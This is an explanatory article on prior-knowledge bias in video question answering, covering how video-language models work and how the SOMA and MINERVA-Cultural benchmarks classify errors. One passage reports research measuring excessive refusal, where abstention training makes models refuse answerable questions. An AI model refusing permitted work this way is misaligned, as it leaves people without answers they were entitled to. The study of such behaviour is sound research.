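# Prior-knowledge bias in video question answering

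## How a model answers a question about a video, and where prior knowledge enters

In video question answering, a model answers a written question about a video. One question used to train such models is what a person descending a cliff relies on for support. A model can give the correct answer, "a rope", without the video, because people who descend cliffs usually hang from one. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from Video-R1-260K, a widely used set of training questions. A model can answer a good part of the set from the wording alone.

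Prior-knowledge bias is the tendency to answer from what is usually true of the world or of a culture instead of from what the video shows. The bias is hard to detect because the answer is often right. But if the climber in this video is on a ladder, the same shortcut gives a confident wrong answer.

### From frames to words

The systems that do this task are video-language models: language models that receive frames from a video along with the question, and answer in text. Most have three parts. A video encoder turns frames into lists of numbers that describe their visual content, a connector converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer. In a survey of the field, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the first two steps as

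z = P(E(x))

where x stands for the frames, E for the encoder, P for the connector and z for the resulting visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or a piece of one. A visual token fills the same kind of slot but carries a bit of picture.

Sampling discards much of the video before the encoder starts. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and convert each frame into 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 otherwise. A ten-minute video therefore becomes 600 frames, or about 40,000 tokens at low resolution and 155,000 otherwise. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Some newer Gemini models can instead choose which stretches of a video to load, but fixed sampling remains the default.

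Researchers often sample more sparsely than that. Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) gave each model 16 frames per clip in *SOMA*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) about body movement in first-person video. The clips last 35.6 seconds on average, so a model gets roughly one frame every two seconds. As Wu and colleagues point out, no encoder can recover an event that appears only in unsampled frames. Compression then removes more information about small objects and short events.

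A recent open model, Qwen3-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the remaining steps. As the Qwen Team (2025) describes in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and a timestamp written as ordinary text precedes each group of frames. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same device for single frames. The visual tokens and the tokens of the question then form one sequence, from which the language model predicts the answer a token at a time. *MultiToP* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations in such models, gives the rule in a form that amounts to

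p(next token | v, q, y)

where v is the visual tokens, q the question and y whatever the model has already written of its answer. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, selects a token, appends it to y and repeats.

Prior knowledge sits in the language model, which is usually trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on any images. The Qwen Team trained the language model underlying Qwen3-VL on about 36 trillion tokens of text, according to its earlier *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Turning it into a video-language model took roughly 2.2 trillion more tokens, about one-sixteenth as many. The first stage of this additional training changed only the connector. The later stages mixed visual material with plain text to preserve the model's language ability, and the second stage contained only a small amount of video.

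So the word "rope" has a high probability after the cliff question before any frame enters the calculation. The frames can raise or lower that probability by an amount that depends on the model and the question, and the formula sets no minimum for that amount.

### Why an answer comes even without frames

The formula can still be computed without v. A question without images is ordinary input for a model trained mostly on text. The scores always convert into probabilities that add up to one, so the model can always produce a next token, and no step in the procedure stops it when evidence is missing. If a model replies that no video came with the question, that is because its training made that reply probable.

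The words the model has already generated then make it more likely to continue in the same direction. Once an answer begins "The climber is holding", the most likely next words name an object. Any doubt about whether there was footage would have had to appear before those words.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with pictures. They asked models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models. Some answers included car number plates and medical diagnoses. The descriptions were worded just like those the models write about real pictures.

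The same team found that accuracy fell when they told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess. A model answering without pictures is therefore apparently doing more than deliberately guessing the most likely option, though it remains unclear why it should do worse when told to guess. Zhang and colleagues report that language models that have never processed an image also answer video questions well above chance.

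### Three situations of evidence

Whether expectation is a fair basis for an answer depends on what the video offers. The cliff question could accompany three quite different videos.

Suppose first that the camera stays on the climber's face and never shows what is supporting the climber. A good model abstains by answering that the footage does not show this. It may add that climbers normally use a rope, as long as it presents this as general knowledge.

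Models often answer questions that assume something the video doesn't show. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, showed a model a video without a cat. The model correctly said there was no cat, but when asked for the cat's breed, it named one. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which people or programs had written every question from the content of the video, so every question had an answer. In their comparison, models with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) handled such questions about as poorly as models with 7 billion.

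Training a model to decline questions can also make it refuse ones it could answer correctly. A model that refused every question would never invent an answer, but it would be useless, so Yoon and colleagues also measured excessive refusal. This is the share of answerable questions that a model got right before the new training but refuses afterwards, out of all the answerable questions it got right before.

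Sampling can produce a variant of this situation. The rope may be in plain view for half a second, between two sampled frames. Someone who watches the whole video will see the answer, but the model received no frame that shows it. Abstaining is still the model's best response, and it could accurately say "the frames do not show it". Tashkovska and colleagues found that most of the models reported too few repetitions of a movement in counting questions, and suspect that the missing repetitions fell between sampled frames.

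**Sometimes the video shows the answer unclearly.** In another video, the camera is far away, and the thin dark line above the climber could be a rope or a crack in the rock. Here it is better for the model to say that the line is probably a rope, because it moves when the climber does, than to give no answer. Such cases are common in first-person video, because a head-mounted camera rarely captures the wearer's body. Tashkovska and colleagues told their human annotators to use indirect cues, such as camera motion and how hands meet objects, when the wearer was out of view. Wu and colleagues would judge models on such hidden content by calibrated uncertainty as well as accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time.

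Finally, the climber may be descending a steel ladder bolted to the rock, with no rope anywhere. **The video contradicts what is usual**, and the good answer is the ladder it shows.

When Tashkovska and colleagues asked models which hand performed an action, the models did much better when the answer was the right hand than when it was the left. Human annotators were right about 90% of the time for either hand, so most of the videos evidently show the hand clearly enough for a person. The researchers' explanation is that right-handed actions dominate the training material and that models default to "right" when the visual evidence is weak. That is plausible, but the humans had the full video and the models had only 16 frames, so evidence that was clear to a person may have been less clear in the frames the models received.

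Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, explains why the same expectation can help when a video is unclear and mislead when the video contradicts it. About 90% of people are right-handed. If we use that as a rough estimate, the odds that a person in a clip is using their right hand are nine to one before anyone looks at it. A blurred frame that is three times as likely if the person is using their left hand lowers the odds to three to one, so "probably the right hand" is still the best answer. If the frame is instead sharp and a hundred times as likely with the left hand, the odds become about eleven to one for the left. A model that still answers "right" has given its expectation far too much weight or failed to extract the evidence from the frame.

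Many tests do not let a model abstain or hedge. The instructions in SOMA, for example, require one letter out of four and nothing else. A model that should answer "the video does not show this" has to pick an option anyway, and prior knowledge is the obvious basis for the choice. Guessing is acceptable on such a test, but the resulting score is misleading if read as a measure of how well the model uses the video.

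### When prior knowledge becomes a fault

Prior knowledge is still necessary for interpreting video. To tell from footage that a rope is holding someone up, a viewer needs to know what a rope looks like and that a taut line on a harness bears weight. Developers deliberately give models this kind of knowledge. The Qwen Team built one large set of training data around animals, plants, landmarks, food and everyday objects, among other things, and argues that visual understanding depends on such knowledge.

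A model misuses prior knowledge when it lets that knowledge replace evidence, as when the frames show a ladder and it answers "a rope", or when it presents that knowledge as something it observed. A model that writes "a blue rope runs through the climber's harness" about a video of the climber's face has misreported what it received, even if there was a blue rope just out of shot. Tashkovska and colleagues' definition of the error covers both answers that follow from expectation rather than evidence and observations that a model invents to support what it expected.

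The prior knowledge involved ranges from general to specific. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question that asks in which event the oldest individual Olympic swimming champion in a video won gold. A model that has learned sports records can choose the men's 50 metres freestyle without the footage. Feng and colleagues distinguish questions whose text gives a model enough information to work out the answer from questions the model met in training and whose answers it recalls. In both cases, an observer sees only a correct answer.

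When a video shows what usually happens, a model that uses the frames and one that ignores them give the same correct answer, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues found such cases when they compared two differently trained versions of one model. Both versions answered correctly, but in their written reasoning one worked from the content of the video and the other eliminated options by their wording. Written reasoning should also be read with caution, because models can convincingly describe images they were never given.

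A more direct check is to run the questions again without the video. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the video and 50 without it, the video added 20 points. This difference does not show which individual answers depended on the video, since a model may guess an answer from the text when the video is missing and find the same answer in the frames when it is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, compares individual answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy for what the answer was based on, which the output does not show.

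### Terms

- A *video-language model* is a language model that also receives sampled video frames, encoded as tokens, and answers in text.
- *Prior knowledge* is what a model has learned in training about what is usual or true, before it receives the video in question.
- A *prior-driven answer* follows from prior knowledge and not from evidence in the video, whether it is right or wrong.
- A *text-only test* is a run in which the model gets the question and any answer options but no video.
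- *Visual gain* is accuracy with the video minus accuracy in the text-only test.
- A *hallucination* is a statement that the video contains something it does not contain.
- A *perceptual error* is a misreading of something that is visible in the frames the model received.
- A *knowledge gap* is a failure that occurs because the model lacks a fact that the question requires.
- A *reasoning trace* is the series of written steps by which a person or a model reaches an answer.
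- An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers or classifies errors.
- A *counterfactual image* is a picture that someone has altered so that it contradicts what is usually true, such as a dog with five legs.
- *Abstention* is the response that the video does not show what the question asks.

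## SOMA: classifying answers that follow expectation instead of the video

A text-only test gives one score for a whole set of questions and doesn't show why a model got any particular question wrong. To find out why, researchers can have the model write out its reasoning and then sort its mistakes by cause. Tashkovska and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne did this for SOMA, their benchmark on body movement in first-person video. One of their four causes is that the model answers from expectation instead of the video.

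SOMA, released in October 2026, contains 1,632 questions with four options each. Some cover the state of the body at a given moment, such as its posture or which hand is in use. Others cover how the body moves or the order in which things happen. The researchers tested 37 models and paid five people to answer every question, which took each person about 93 hours. The people averaged 68.5% correct. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, reached 50.0%, and random guessing would give 25%.

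### Removing what the wording gives away

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,928 candidate questions, nearly all of the total, from the time-stamped written descriptions that come with the footage. Many were easy to answer without watching anything, so the researchers gave each question to four models without the video: Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B. The prompt told the models that they had not seen the video and should use world knowledge, common sense and any clues in the wording, and guess if they had to. The researchers dropped any question that two or more of the four models answered correctly.

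This filter removed 1,801 candidates, or 45.9%. Human review of the other 2,127 removed 596 and changed 586. The researchers then added 101 handwritten questions from an annotator about counting repetitions.

It is tempting to read the 45.9% as the share of questions that prior knowledge can answer, but that would be too high. If four models guess at random among four options, at least two of them will be right in

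1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 26%

of cases. The rates for single tasks are more informative when set against that baseline. The filter removed 62.4% of the questions about posture and 53.7% of those about which hand is in use. For questions about what follows a particular occurrence of a repeated action, such as the second time someone opens the fridge, it removed 30.8%, which is not much more than luck would.

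The filter removes questions whose expected answer is correct, so expectation is misleading in a larger share of those that remain. A model that relies on expectation will therefore do worse on SOMA than on ordinary footage. That suits a test of perception, but the best model's 50% score is not an estimate of how often it would be right about ordinary daily activity.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

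Tashkovska and colleagues derived their error types by reading some of the wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets the one type that most directly leads to the option the model chose.

A *visual grounding error* is a mistake about who or what is involved. In the published example, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B missed the remote control in the clip and concluded that the camera wearer was holding no device. A *motion and body-state perception error* is a misreading of the wearer's own body, including posture, direction of movement and the limb in use. Gemma described the wearer as lifting clothes off a sofa instead of throwing them onto it. In a *temporal localization error*, the model recognises the right events but puts them at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

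The fourth type is *prior-driven inference*, in which the answer "follows from expectation rather than evidence", sometimes supported by invented observations. Under the definition, the expectation may come from common sense about how procedures go, default assumptions, reinterpreting the wording of the question or options, or assumptions about the dataset.

Suppose a clip shows someone making tea. If a model answers that the tea bag went in before the water because that is the usual order, it is using common sense about procedures. If it answers "the right hand" because most people are right-handed, it is using a default assumption. If it chooses an option by taking "holding" to mean "holding still", it is reinterpreting the wording. If it avoids "neither hand" because such tests seldom make that the correct option, it is using an assumption about the dataset.

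The label covers more than prior knowledge, because reinterpreting a question and second-guessing a dataset have more to do with taking tests than with knowing what is usual in the world. The researchers' own example is a borderline case. Qwen3.8-27B correctly described both hands as acting, but according to the caption, it then "overrides that observation with the expectation that the manipulating hand is the answer". Its mistake was apparently a wrong guess about what the question meant, which a person taking an exam could also make.

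### How two judges labelled 400 traces

The labelling went as follows.

1. The researchers chose Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the latest models from the two open families that did best on SOMA.
2. They selected 200 questions, spread across the tasks, that both models had answered wrongly. With one reasoning trace per model and question, this gave 400 traces.
3. They passed every trace to two LLM judges from different companies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked independently of each other. A judge received the question, the correct answer, the model's reasoning and choice, and the written descriptions of what happens in the clip.
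4. The judge compared the reasoning with the descriptions, assigned one of the four types and quoted the passage that showed the error.
5. The researchers checked a sample of the labels against the clips and found the types and quotations consistent with the definitions.

Because of the quotations, anyone can look up the passage and dispute the label. But the judges compared each trace with a written description of the clip, so if a trace mentions something that is visible in the clip but missing from the description, a judge has no good way to tell whether the model saw it or made it up.

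The judges gave the same label to 80.0% of the traces. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of about 35%.

That is good agreement overall, but kappa covers all four types together, so agreement on "prior-driven inference", the label that matters most here, could still be poor. For example, if each judge had given that label to 40 traces and only 15 of these were the same, they would have disagreed on 50 traces, which is fewer than the 80 disagreements they actually had.

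The most common cause of error on questions about the body's state and movement was misreading the wearer's body, and both models also had trouble placing events in time. Prior-driven inference and faulty visual grounding accounted for smaller shares of the errors in all three groups of tasks.

*Video-Index* (2026), a benchmark assembled from existing ones, gives expectation a much larger role. It traces a reference model's errors to causes, and "language priors" are the largest detailed category on 30 of the 35 benchmarks with such a breakdown, with a median share of 54.6%. The questions may explain part of the difference, since limbs and timing are hard to make out in first-person video, but the rules for assigning causes probably matter too.

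SOMA labels each error only with its most direct cause, which affects how often each cause is counted. *SciVideoBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific videos, can count several causes for the same wrong answer. Misperception contributed to 70.68% of the errors, faulty reasoning to 63.25% and missing domain knowledge to 49.40%. These add up to 183%, or nearly two causes per error.

Prior knowledge is often the less direct explanation for an error. Suppose a model writes that the wearer picks up a cup with the right hand, when it was the left. The judge sees a claim about a limb that contradicts the description, which fits the definition of a perception error. But the model may have made the claim because it expected the right hand. The definition of prior-driven inference includes invented observations, but these can look identical to misread ones in the model's answer. SOMA's count of prior-driven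 errors is therefore probably too low.

### Labels applied by people

LLMs do much of this labelling in recent benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to assign a primary cause to each of 8,573 failures, and *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label questions rather than errors, sorting them by the shortcut that makes them answerable without video.

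The closest label that people have applied to video answers appears to be in *MMVU* (Zhao et al., 2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions in fields such as medicine and engineering. The researchers analysed by hand 50 wrong answers from each of four 2024 models, including GPT-4o, referring to expert-written reasoning for each question and a note of the knowledge it required. They put 20% of the errors, about 40 answers, under "Heavy Reliance on Textual Information". They define this error as depending mainly on text, especially in multiple-choice questions, where the model weighs each option without using the content of the video.

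This label overlaps only partly with prior-driven inference. In one MMVU case, a model used the knowledge that bats often live in unsanitary places to conclude that poor hygiene had caused virus outbreaks. In another, it correctly read a row of ascending numbers but mistook them for the numbers to be sorted, when they were the position labels of a list. SOMA's definition could cover both, since in each the model relied on something it knew instead of what the video showed. Zhao and colleagues classified the first as misuse or lack of domain knowledge in reasoning (27% of errors) and the second as misuse or lack of domain knowledge in perception (20%). Both categories mix knowledge that a model misapplied with knowledge it didn't have.

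Other classifications have no category for this error. *MMR-V* (2025) sorts 100 wrong answers by GPT-4o into six types, which include insufficient knowledge and hallucination but not reliance on prior knowledge. It does describe the largest type, a lack of visual reasoning, in similar terms, as models' tendency to look briefly at the frames next to the one in question and then reason from the text.

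The human analysis in *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) found that 44% of the errors on questions about a character's reaction or motives came from a lack of world knowledge, such as what a facial expression means in its context. This is the opposite of relying too much on prior knowledge. For still pictures, however, *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) lists a "Statistical Frequency Bias" among the errors models make about counter-intuitive scenes.

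None of these studies had human annotators label answers about videos with "prior knowledge bias" or an equivalent. In SOMA, people defined the label and checked a sample, but LLM judges applied it.

### What a trace can prove

How closely LLM judges agree with people depends on what they judge. In *MINERVA*, Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025) asked human raters to score 400 reasoning traces from three models on whether the model perceived things correctly, found the right moment in the video, reasoned logically, and included every necessary step. There was no score for prior knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Pro then scored the same traces using human-written reasoning for each question. Its scores correlated well with the human ones for finding the right moment (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), fairly well for perception (0.59), and weakly for logic (0.17).

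This makes sense because a judge can use a written reference to check when something happened, but not whether a conclusion follows from the observations before it. Calling an answer prior-driven depends partly on that second judgement. SOMA's judges are newer models and may be better at it, but their agreement with each other is weaker evidence of this than agreement with people would be.

Even a perfect judge would see only the text of a model's trace. That text can prove that the model made a false statement about the clip or offered an expectation as its reason, but not that the stated reason produced the answer.

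In one of Nagrani and colleagues' examples, the question asked for the sum of all the numbers visible on a Wago 221, a connector for electrical wires, and the correct option was 348.34. The model wrote that the transcript did not give the numbers, guessed at the digits on "typical Wago 221 models", added them up to 8, and chose 348.34 on the grounds that there might be other small digits. Anyone labelling this trace would say that the model relied on prior knowledge, because the trace refers to what is typical of the product. But a sum of 8 hardly explains the choice of 348.34, so something else seems to have favoured that option, and the trace doesn't show what.

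Visual detail doesn't make a reasoning trace more reliable evidence, because the models that Asadi and colleagues tested described pictures they had never received. Asking for a trace can also change the answer. When Tashkovska and colleagues told models to reason step by step, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 47.0% to 50.9%, while that of Molmo2-8B, another open model, fell from 40.6% to 30.8%. A written trace may record a different process from the one that produces a one-letter answer.

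To establish what causes a model's answer, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. For questions about hands, they could mirror the clip, which turns a left hand into a right hand. A model that answers "right" for both versions is not basing its answer on the hand it was shown.

The answer options can also be written so that a wrong choice reveals the source of the error. In *When Perception Collides with Priors*, Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) generated 984 short videos in which something impossible happens between an ordinary beginning and an ordinary end, such as a banana turning into a phone. An LLM checked that the normal outcome was the most intuitive choice for anyone who hadn't seen the video. InternVL3.5, an open model, identified what happened in 96.7% of normal videos but in only 28.8% of the impossible ones. Its accuracy on the impossible videos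 fell to 13.1% when it was instructed to reason step by step.

When the same model received a detailed written description instead of the video, it scored 99.2%, so it could accept an impossible event when the evidence was clearly written out. Tong and colleagues also found the reverse fault in LLaVA-Video, which recognised 72.6% of the impossible events but scored only 27.7% when told to ignore the video and answer from common sense.

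### The right-hand bias

SOMA's questions about which hand the wearer uses provide evidence that doesn't depend on traces. Averaged over the 37 models, accuracy was 78.8% when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3% when it was the left. The human evaluators scored 89.8% and 92.7%, respectively. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro and EgoThinker-7B did better on the right hand. Accuracy on the left hand ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%, and the strongest models tended to have a smaller gap between the two hands.

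With the same illustrative prior of 90% for the right hand, Bayes' rule still gives "right" a probability of 69% when the frames favour "left" by 4 to 1. The answer changes to "left" only if the frames favour it by more than 9 to 1. A gap like this can therefore arise even if a model weighs its evidence correctly. Such a model will answer nearly all right-hand clips correctly and miss every left-hand clip in which its evidence for "left" falls short of 9 to 1.

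People also expect to see right hands, but the evaluators showed no such gap, presumably because most clips gave them evidence far stronger than that expectation. If so, the gap reflects weak perception at least as much as a strong prior. The result with written descriptions in place of impossible videos also fits this explanation.

The weak evidence seems to come mostly from the models failing to get the answer from usable frames, rather than from the limit of 16 frames per clip. When Tashkovska and colleagues varied the number of frames from 1 to 64 for nine models, going beyond 16 added at most half a point on average. Scores on questions about the state of the body, which include those about hands, levelled off early.

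The illustration is simplified. About 90% of people are right-handed, but the share of actions done with the right hand can differ, because right-handed people also use their left hand, for example to hold a jar while opening it. Every question also has four options, so a wrong answer to a left-hand question may be something other than "right".

If the four models in the text-only filter had answered "right" whenever they had no video, they would have got the right-hand questions correct, and the researchers would have removed those questions. Most of the right-hand questions that remain are ones that no more than one of the four models could guess. Models with the video still did far better on these than on left-hand questions, which suggests that the default to "right" depends less on the wording of the questions than on how models interpret unclear footage of hands. This fits the view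 of Tashkovska and colleagues that the default comes from the training material.

Models also have different defaults. On questions about counting repetitions, 24 of the 37 models mostly counted too few and 12 mostly counted too many. Qwen3-VL-8B was too low in 89.7% of its wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was too high in 84.4%. Repetitions that fall between the sampled frames can explain low counts but not high ones. The researchers suggest that a model that can't count the repetitions falls back on its own prior. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't show where a prior for high or low numbers would come from.

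### Questions that only expectation can answer

One SOMA task is to predict what a person does next after the clip stops. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 44.5% on it, 10 points above the human evaluators' 34.5%. On another task, where the question is often about a body part that is out of view, the best model led by about one point. Both tasks require inference, and Tashkovska and colleagues point out that seeing well gives people little advantage there.

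The best of the 37 models scored 10 points above the average of five people, but most of the models scored below that average. The lead does not show that the video was unnecessary, because the filter had already removed the questions that at least two models could answer from the wording. A model can use the clip to identify what the person is in the middle of doing, then use prior knowledge of how such activities usually continue.

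The label "prior-driven inference" fits this task badly, because both correct and wrong predictions follow from expectation. The researchers spread their 200 questions across the tasks, so the judges presumably had to label some wrong predictions too.

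## MINERVA-Cultural: when cultural knowledge stands in for the video

During Holi, the Hindu spring festival, people light a bonfire on the eve and throw coloured powder the next day. Someone who knows this could say which came first in a video of the festival without watching it. Language models can learn many expectations like this because they train on a large number of written descriptions of the rules that rituals, sports and recipes follow.

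Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) built *CURVE*, also called *MINERVA-Cultural*, to collect questions that a model can't answer from such knowledge. The benchmark comes mostly from Google DeepMind and appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2026. It has 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 locales, each a language paired with a country, such as Tamil in India or Spanish in Mexico. The videos show sports, food, festivals, tourism, rituals and education, and run from one minute to over an hour. Every question is in the language of its video and has no answer options, so a model can't eliminate implausible ones.

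### Questions that general knowledge cannot answer

In each locale, native speakers called curators wrote the questions, the answers and the numbered steps that lead from the video to the answer. A second group, the auditors, checked their work. Curators were told to write questions that a person could not answer from the sound alone, from text on the screen, from a single frame or from general knowledge. They could look things up online but could not use an LLM for anything.

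The guidelines include a rejected question about Holi, which asked for the order of three events: people throwing coloured powder and water on each other, lighting the bonfire, and sharing sweets with family and friends. It was rejected because general knowledge of the festival is enough to answer it.

One accepted question is about kabaddi, a team sport in which players take turns raiding the other side's half. The question is how many empty raids, meaning raids that score no points, took place between a certain player's injury and the first time a team asked for a review. The answer is five. A viewer has to know what an empty raid is, but can't work out the number from knowledge of kabaddi alone.

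Cultural knowledge can suggest the right answer to a question about a video, a wrong answer, or no answer. The curators' rule removes questions where it suggests the right answer, and for the kabaddi question it suggests none. Questions where it suggests a wrong answer would be the best test of prior-knowledge bias. The Holi question would become one if the video showed the sweets before the bonfire. But the guidelines did not instruct curators to look for videos that depart from custom, so the benchmark probably contains few such questions.

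To check how well people applied the rule, the researchers first went through a trial sample of 10% of the data. They used translation tools and vision-language models to spot questions that were too easy, and explained the problems to the curators and auditors. Auditors later reviewed half of all the data and answered half the questions themselves without seeing the curators' answers. These checks rely on human judgement much more than SOMA's automatic filter did.

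*NARU* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of long Japanese videos, automates the step. Models wrote multiple-choice questions, and a model called a "blind solver" tried to answer them without the video. Other models identified the clue that gave an answer away and rewrote the question. Native speakers then verified the results, leaving 1,481 questions.

One example in MINERVA-Cultural shows why cultural questions are difficult to write. A host offers a guest another cup of coffee, and the model has to infer what the host means. In some situations in Japan, the offer is a polite signal that the visit is over. A model that doesn't know this convention will take the offer literally, while one that does may apply it to every host who offers coffee, including those who are just being generous. The model needs the rest of the scene to tell which the host means. A blind solver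 should catch a question that can be answered from the convention alone, but only if the solver knows the convention. A native curator is more likely to notice the problem.

### From written steps to a graph of evidence

Singh and colleagues also use the curators' written steps to locate where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They break the solution into pieces and check them one at a time, whereas Nagrani and colleagues scored whole reasoning traces in the earlier MINERVA benchmark.

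An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first converts the curator's steps into a graph. Each node is a single piece of evidence: an observation from one moment in the video, a fact from outside it, or a conclusion drawn from other pieces. An arrow between two nodes means that the second depends on the first. Questions need five pieces of evidence on average, about three of which come from specific moments in the video.

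The model under test then answers the question and writes out its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now acting as judge, starts with the nodes that depend on nothing else and looks for each piece of evidence in the model's trace. If the evidence is there, the judge follows the arrows to the next nodes. If it is missing, the judge labels the failure and leaves everything that depends on it undecided. The judge doesn't record an error when the model takes a different but valid route, such as recognising a city from a signboard instead of a landmark. Such routes appeared in only 2% of questions.

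Finally, the judge writes a hint that contains the correct evidence for the failed node but reveals nothing about the undecided ones. The model tries again with the same video and question, plus the hint. This repeats until the model has every piece of evidence.

The supplement to *CURVE* follows a Tamil question about one raid through this procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro first looked at the wrong part of the video. After a hint gave it the time of the raid, it found one player's number but could not locate the other players. It answered correctly on the third attempt. GPT-5 found the right moment immediately but identified none of the players, and needed one hint. A simple accuracy score would not distinguish between the two models' failures on the first attempt.

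Repeating the procedure matters because about 22% of Gemini's errors were found only after the first round. These included 78 reasoning errors that earlier perception errors had hidden. SOMA's judges gave each wrong answer a single label, whereas the error rates here imply about two errors per wrong answer.

### Six error types and the order of checking

When evidence is missing, the judge goes through seven checks in order and stops at the first that applies. There are six labels, because the first and last checks lead to the same one.

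| Order | What the judge looks for | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model misunderstood the question or planned its search badly | Reasoning |
| 2 | The plan was right, but the model relied on an incorrect fact or search result | Knowledge |
| 3 | The model did not search the right part of the video | Temporal localization |
| 4 | At the right moment, the model missed something or counted too few | Spatial grounding |
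| 5 | The model found the right thing but got its colour, text or type wrong | Attribute misidentification |
| 6 | The model invented something or counted too many | Spurious object or event |
| 7 | The model had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | Reasoning |

A "knowledge" error here means that a fact is wrong or missing. In the paper's example, a model recognises the Japanese flag but can't recall that Tokyo is the capital. Prior-knowledge bias is a different fault. If a Holi video shows the sweets first, a model might still put the bonfire first because that is the custom. The model's knowledge of Holi is correct, so the second check doesn't apply. The judge might decide that the model never planned to search the video (reasoning), that it failed to look at the right moment (temporal localization), or that it overlooked the sweets (spatial grounding). The benchmark has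 no equivalent of SOMA's "prior-driven inference", so these errors are spread across the other labels.

The judge could perhaps stretch the knowledge label to cover the Holi case, since the general definition includes failing to "apply" correct knowledge. But the checking instructions mention only incorrect facts.

The order of the checks also lowers the count of inventions. A model that describes a bonfire that isn't in the video has usually also missed what was there instead, so the fourth check applies before the judge reaches the sixth.

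A Mexican example shows how much information a single error label can leave out. On its first attempt, GPT-5 concluded that it didn't know the answer, and the judge labelled this a reasoning error because the model had made no plan. With a hint, the model found the right person, a crouching commentator, but misidentified him as Luis García. The judge labelled this attribute misidentification rather than a knowledge failure, on the grounds that the model had located its target and then failed at the visual task of naming him.

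But a name isn't visible the way the colour of a shirt is. GPT-5 may have misread the man's face, which would be a perceptual error, or it may never have learned who he was, which would be a knowledge gap. It may also have given the name its training made most likely for a Mexican sports broadcast, since a well-known football commentator in Mexico is called Luis García. That would be a prior-driven answer, but all three would get the same label.

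A British question more clearly showed a gap in the models' knowledge. Both models needed a hint to find a book with a ripped corner, but then correctly identified its author. Neither could name the college the author had attended, which the video didn't mention.

### What the models got wrong

Singh and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on the full benchmark. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.1%, and GPT-5 came second with 42.2%. A separate group of local people, who could search the web but not use an LLM, scored 95.2%. Newer models appear to have no published scores, and the gap may well be much smaller now.

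The judge analysed the wrong answers of the top two models in six locales. The following rates are errors per 100 questions, counting all questions, even those the model answered correctly, in the total.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| Spatial grounding | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Attribute misidentification | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Spurious object or event | 6.8 | 3.8 |
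| Reasoning | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Knowledge | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The researchers group the first four types together as "cultural visual perception", which accounts for about 75% of all failures. The label covers any perception error on this benchmark, because every question involves something cultural, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the failures happen because the models don't understand the culture. A model that looks at the wrong minute of a kabaddi match might do the same with a tennis match. The researchers acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect general weaknesses in vision, and that they can't separate these from cultural errors.

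Culture or language seems to matter somewhat. In Tamil and Arabic, the models made 1.4 times as many perception errors as in the other four locales. Across all 18 locales, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Korean (64.3%) and Indonesian (56.0%) and worst in Tamil (31.6%) and Telugu (28.0%), while people scored above 92% in all four. The researchers suggest that the differences may depend on how common each language and culture is in the training data. That fits the two South Indian languages, but Russian, which is common online, had the third-lowest score at 36.2%.

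Missing facts were a minor problem by comparison. Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score by only 2.6 points, to 44.8%. This small gain is consistent with the low rate of knowledge errors, though a model also has to recognise what is in the video before it can search for it. Web search probably would not correct prior-driven answers, because a search for Holi, for example, returns the usual order of events, the same order the model's answer was already based on.

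The labels look fairly reliable. The researchers ran the judge three times on each question and took the majority verdict. They also checked a random 60 questions by hand and agreed with the judge 88.5% of the time. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 as judge in one round, the shares of perception and reasoning errors changed by no more than about two points. But the researchers and both judges chose from the same six labels, so their agreement shows that they applied the labels consistently but couldn't have revealed a missing label.

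### Whether a low text-only score rules out cultural priors

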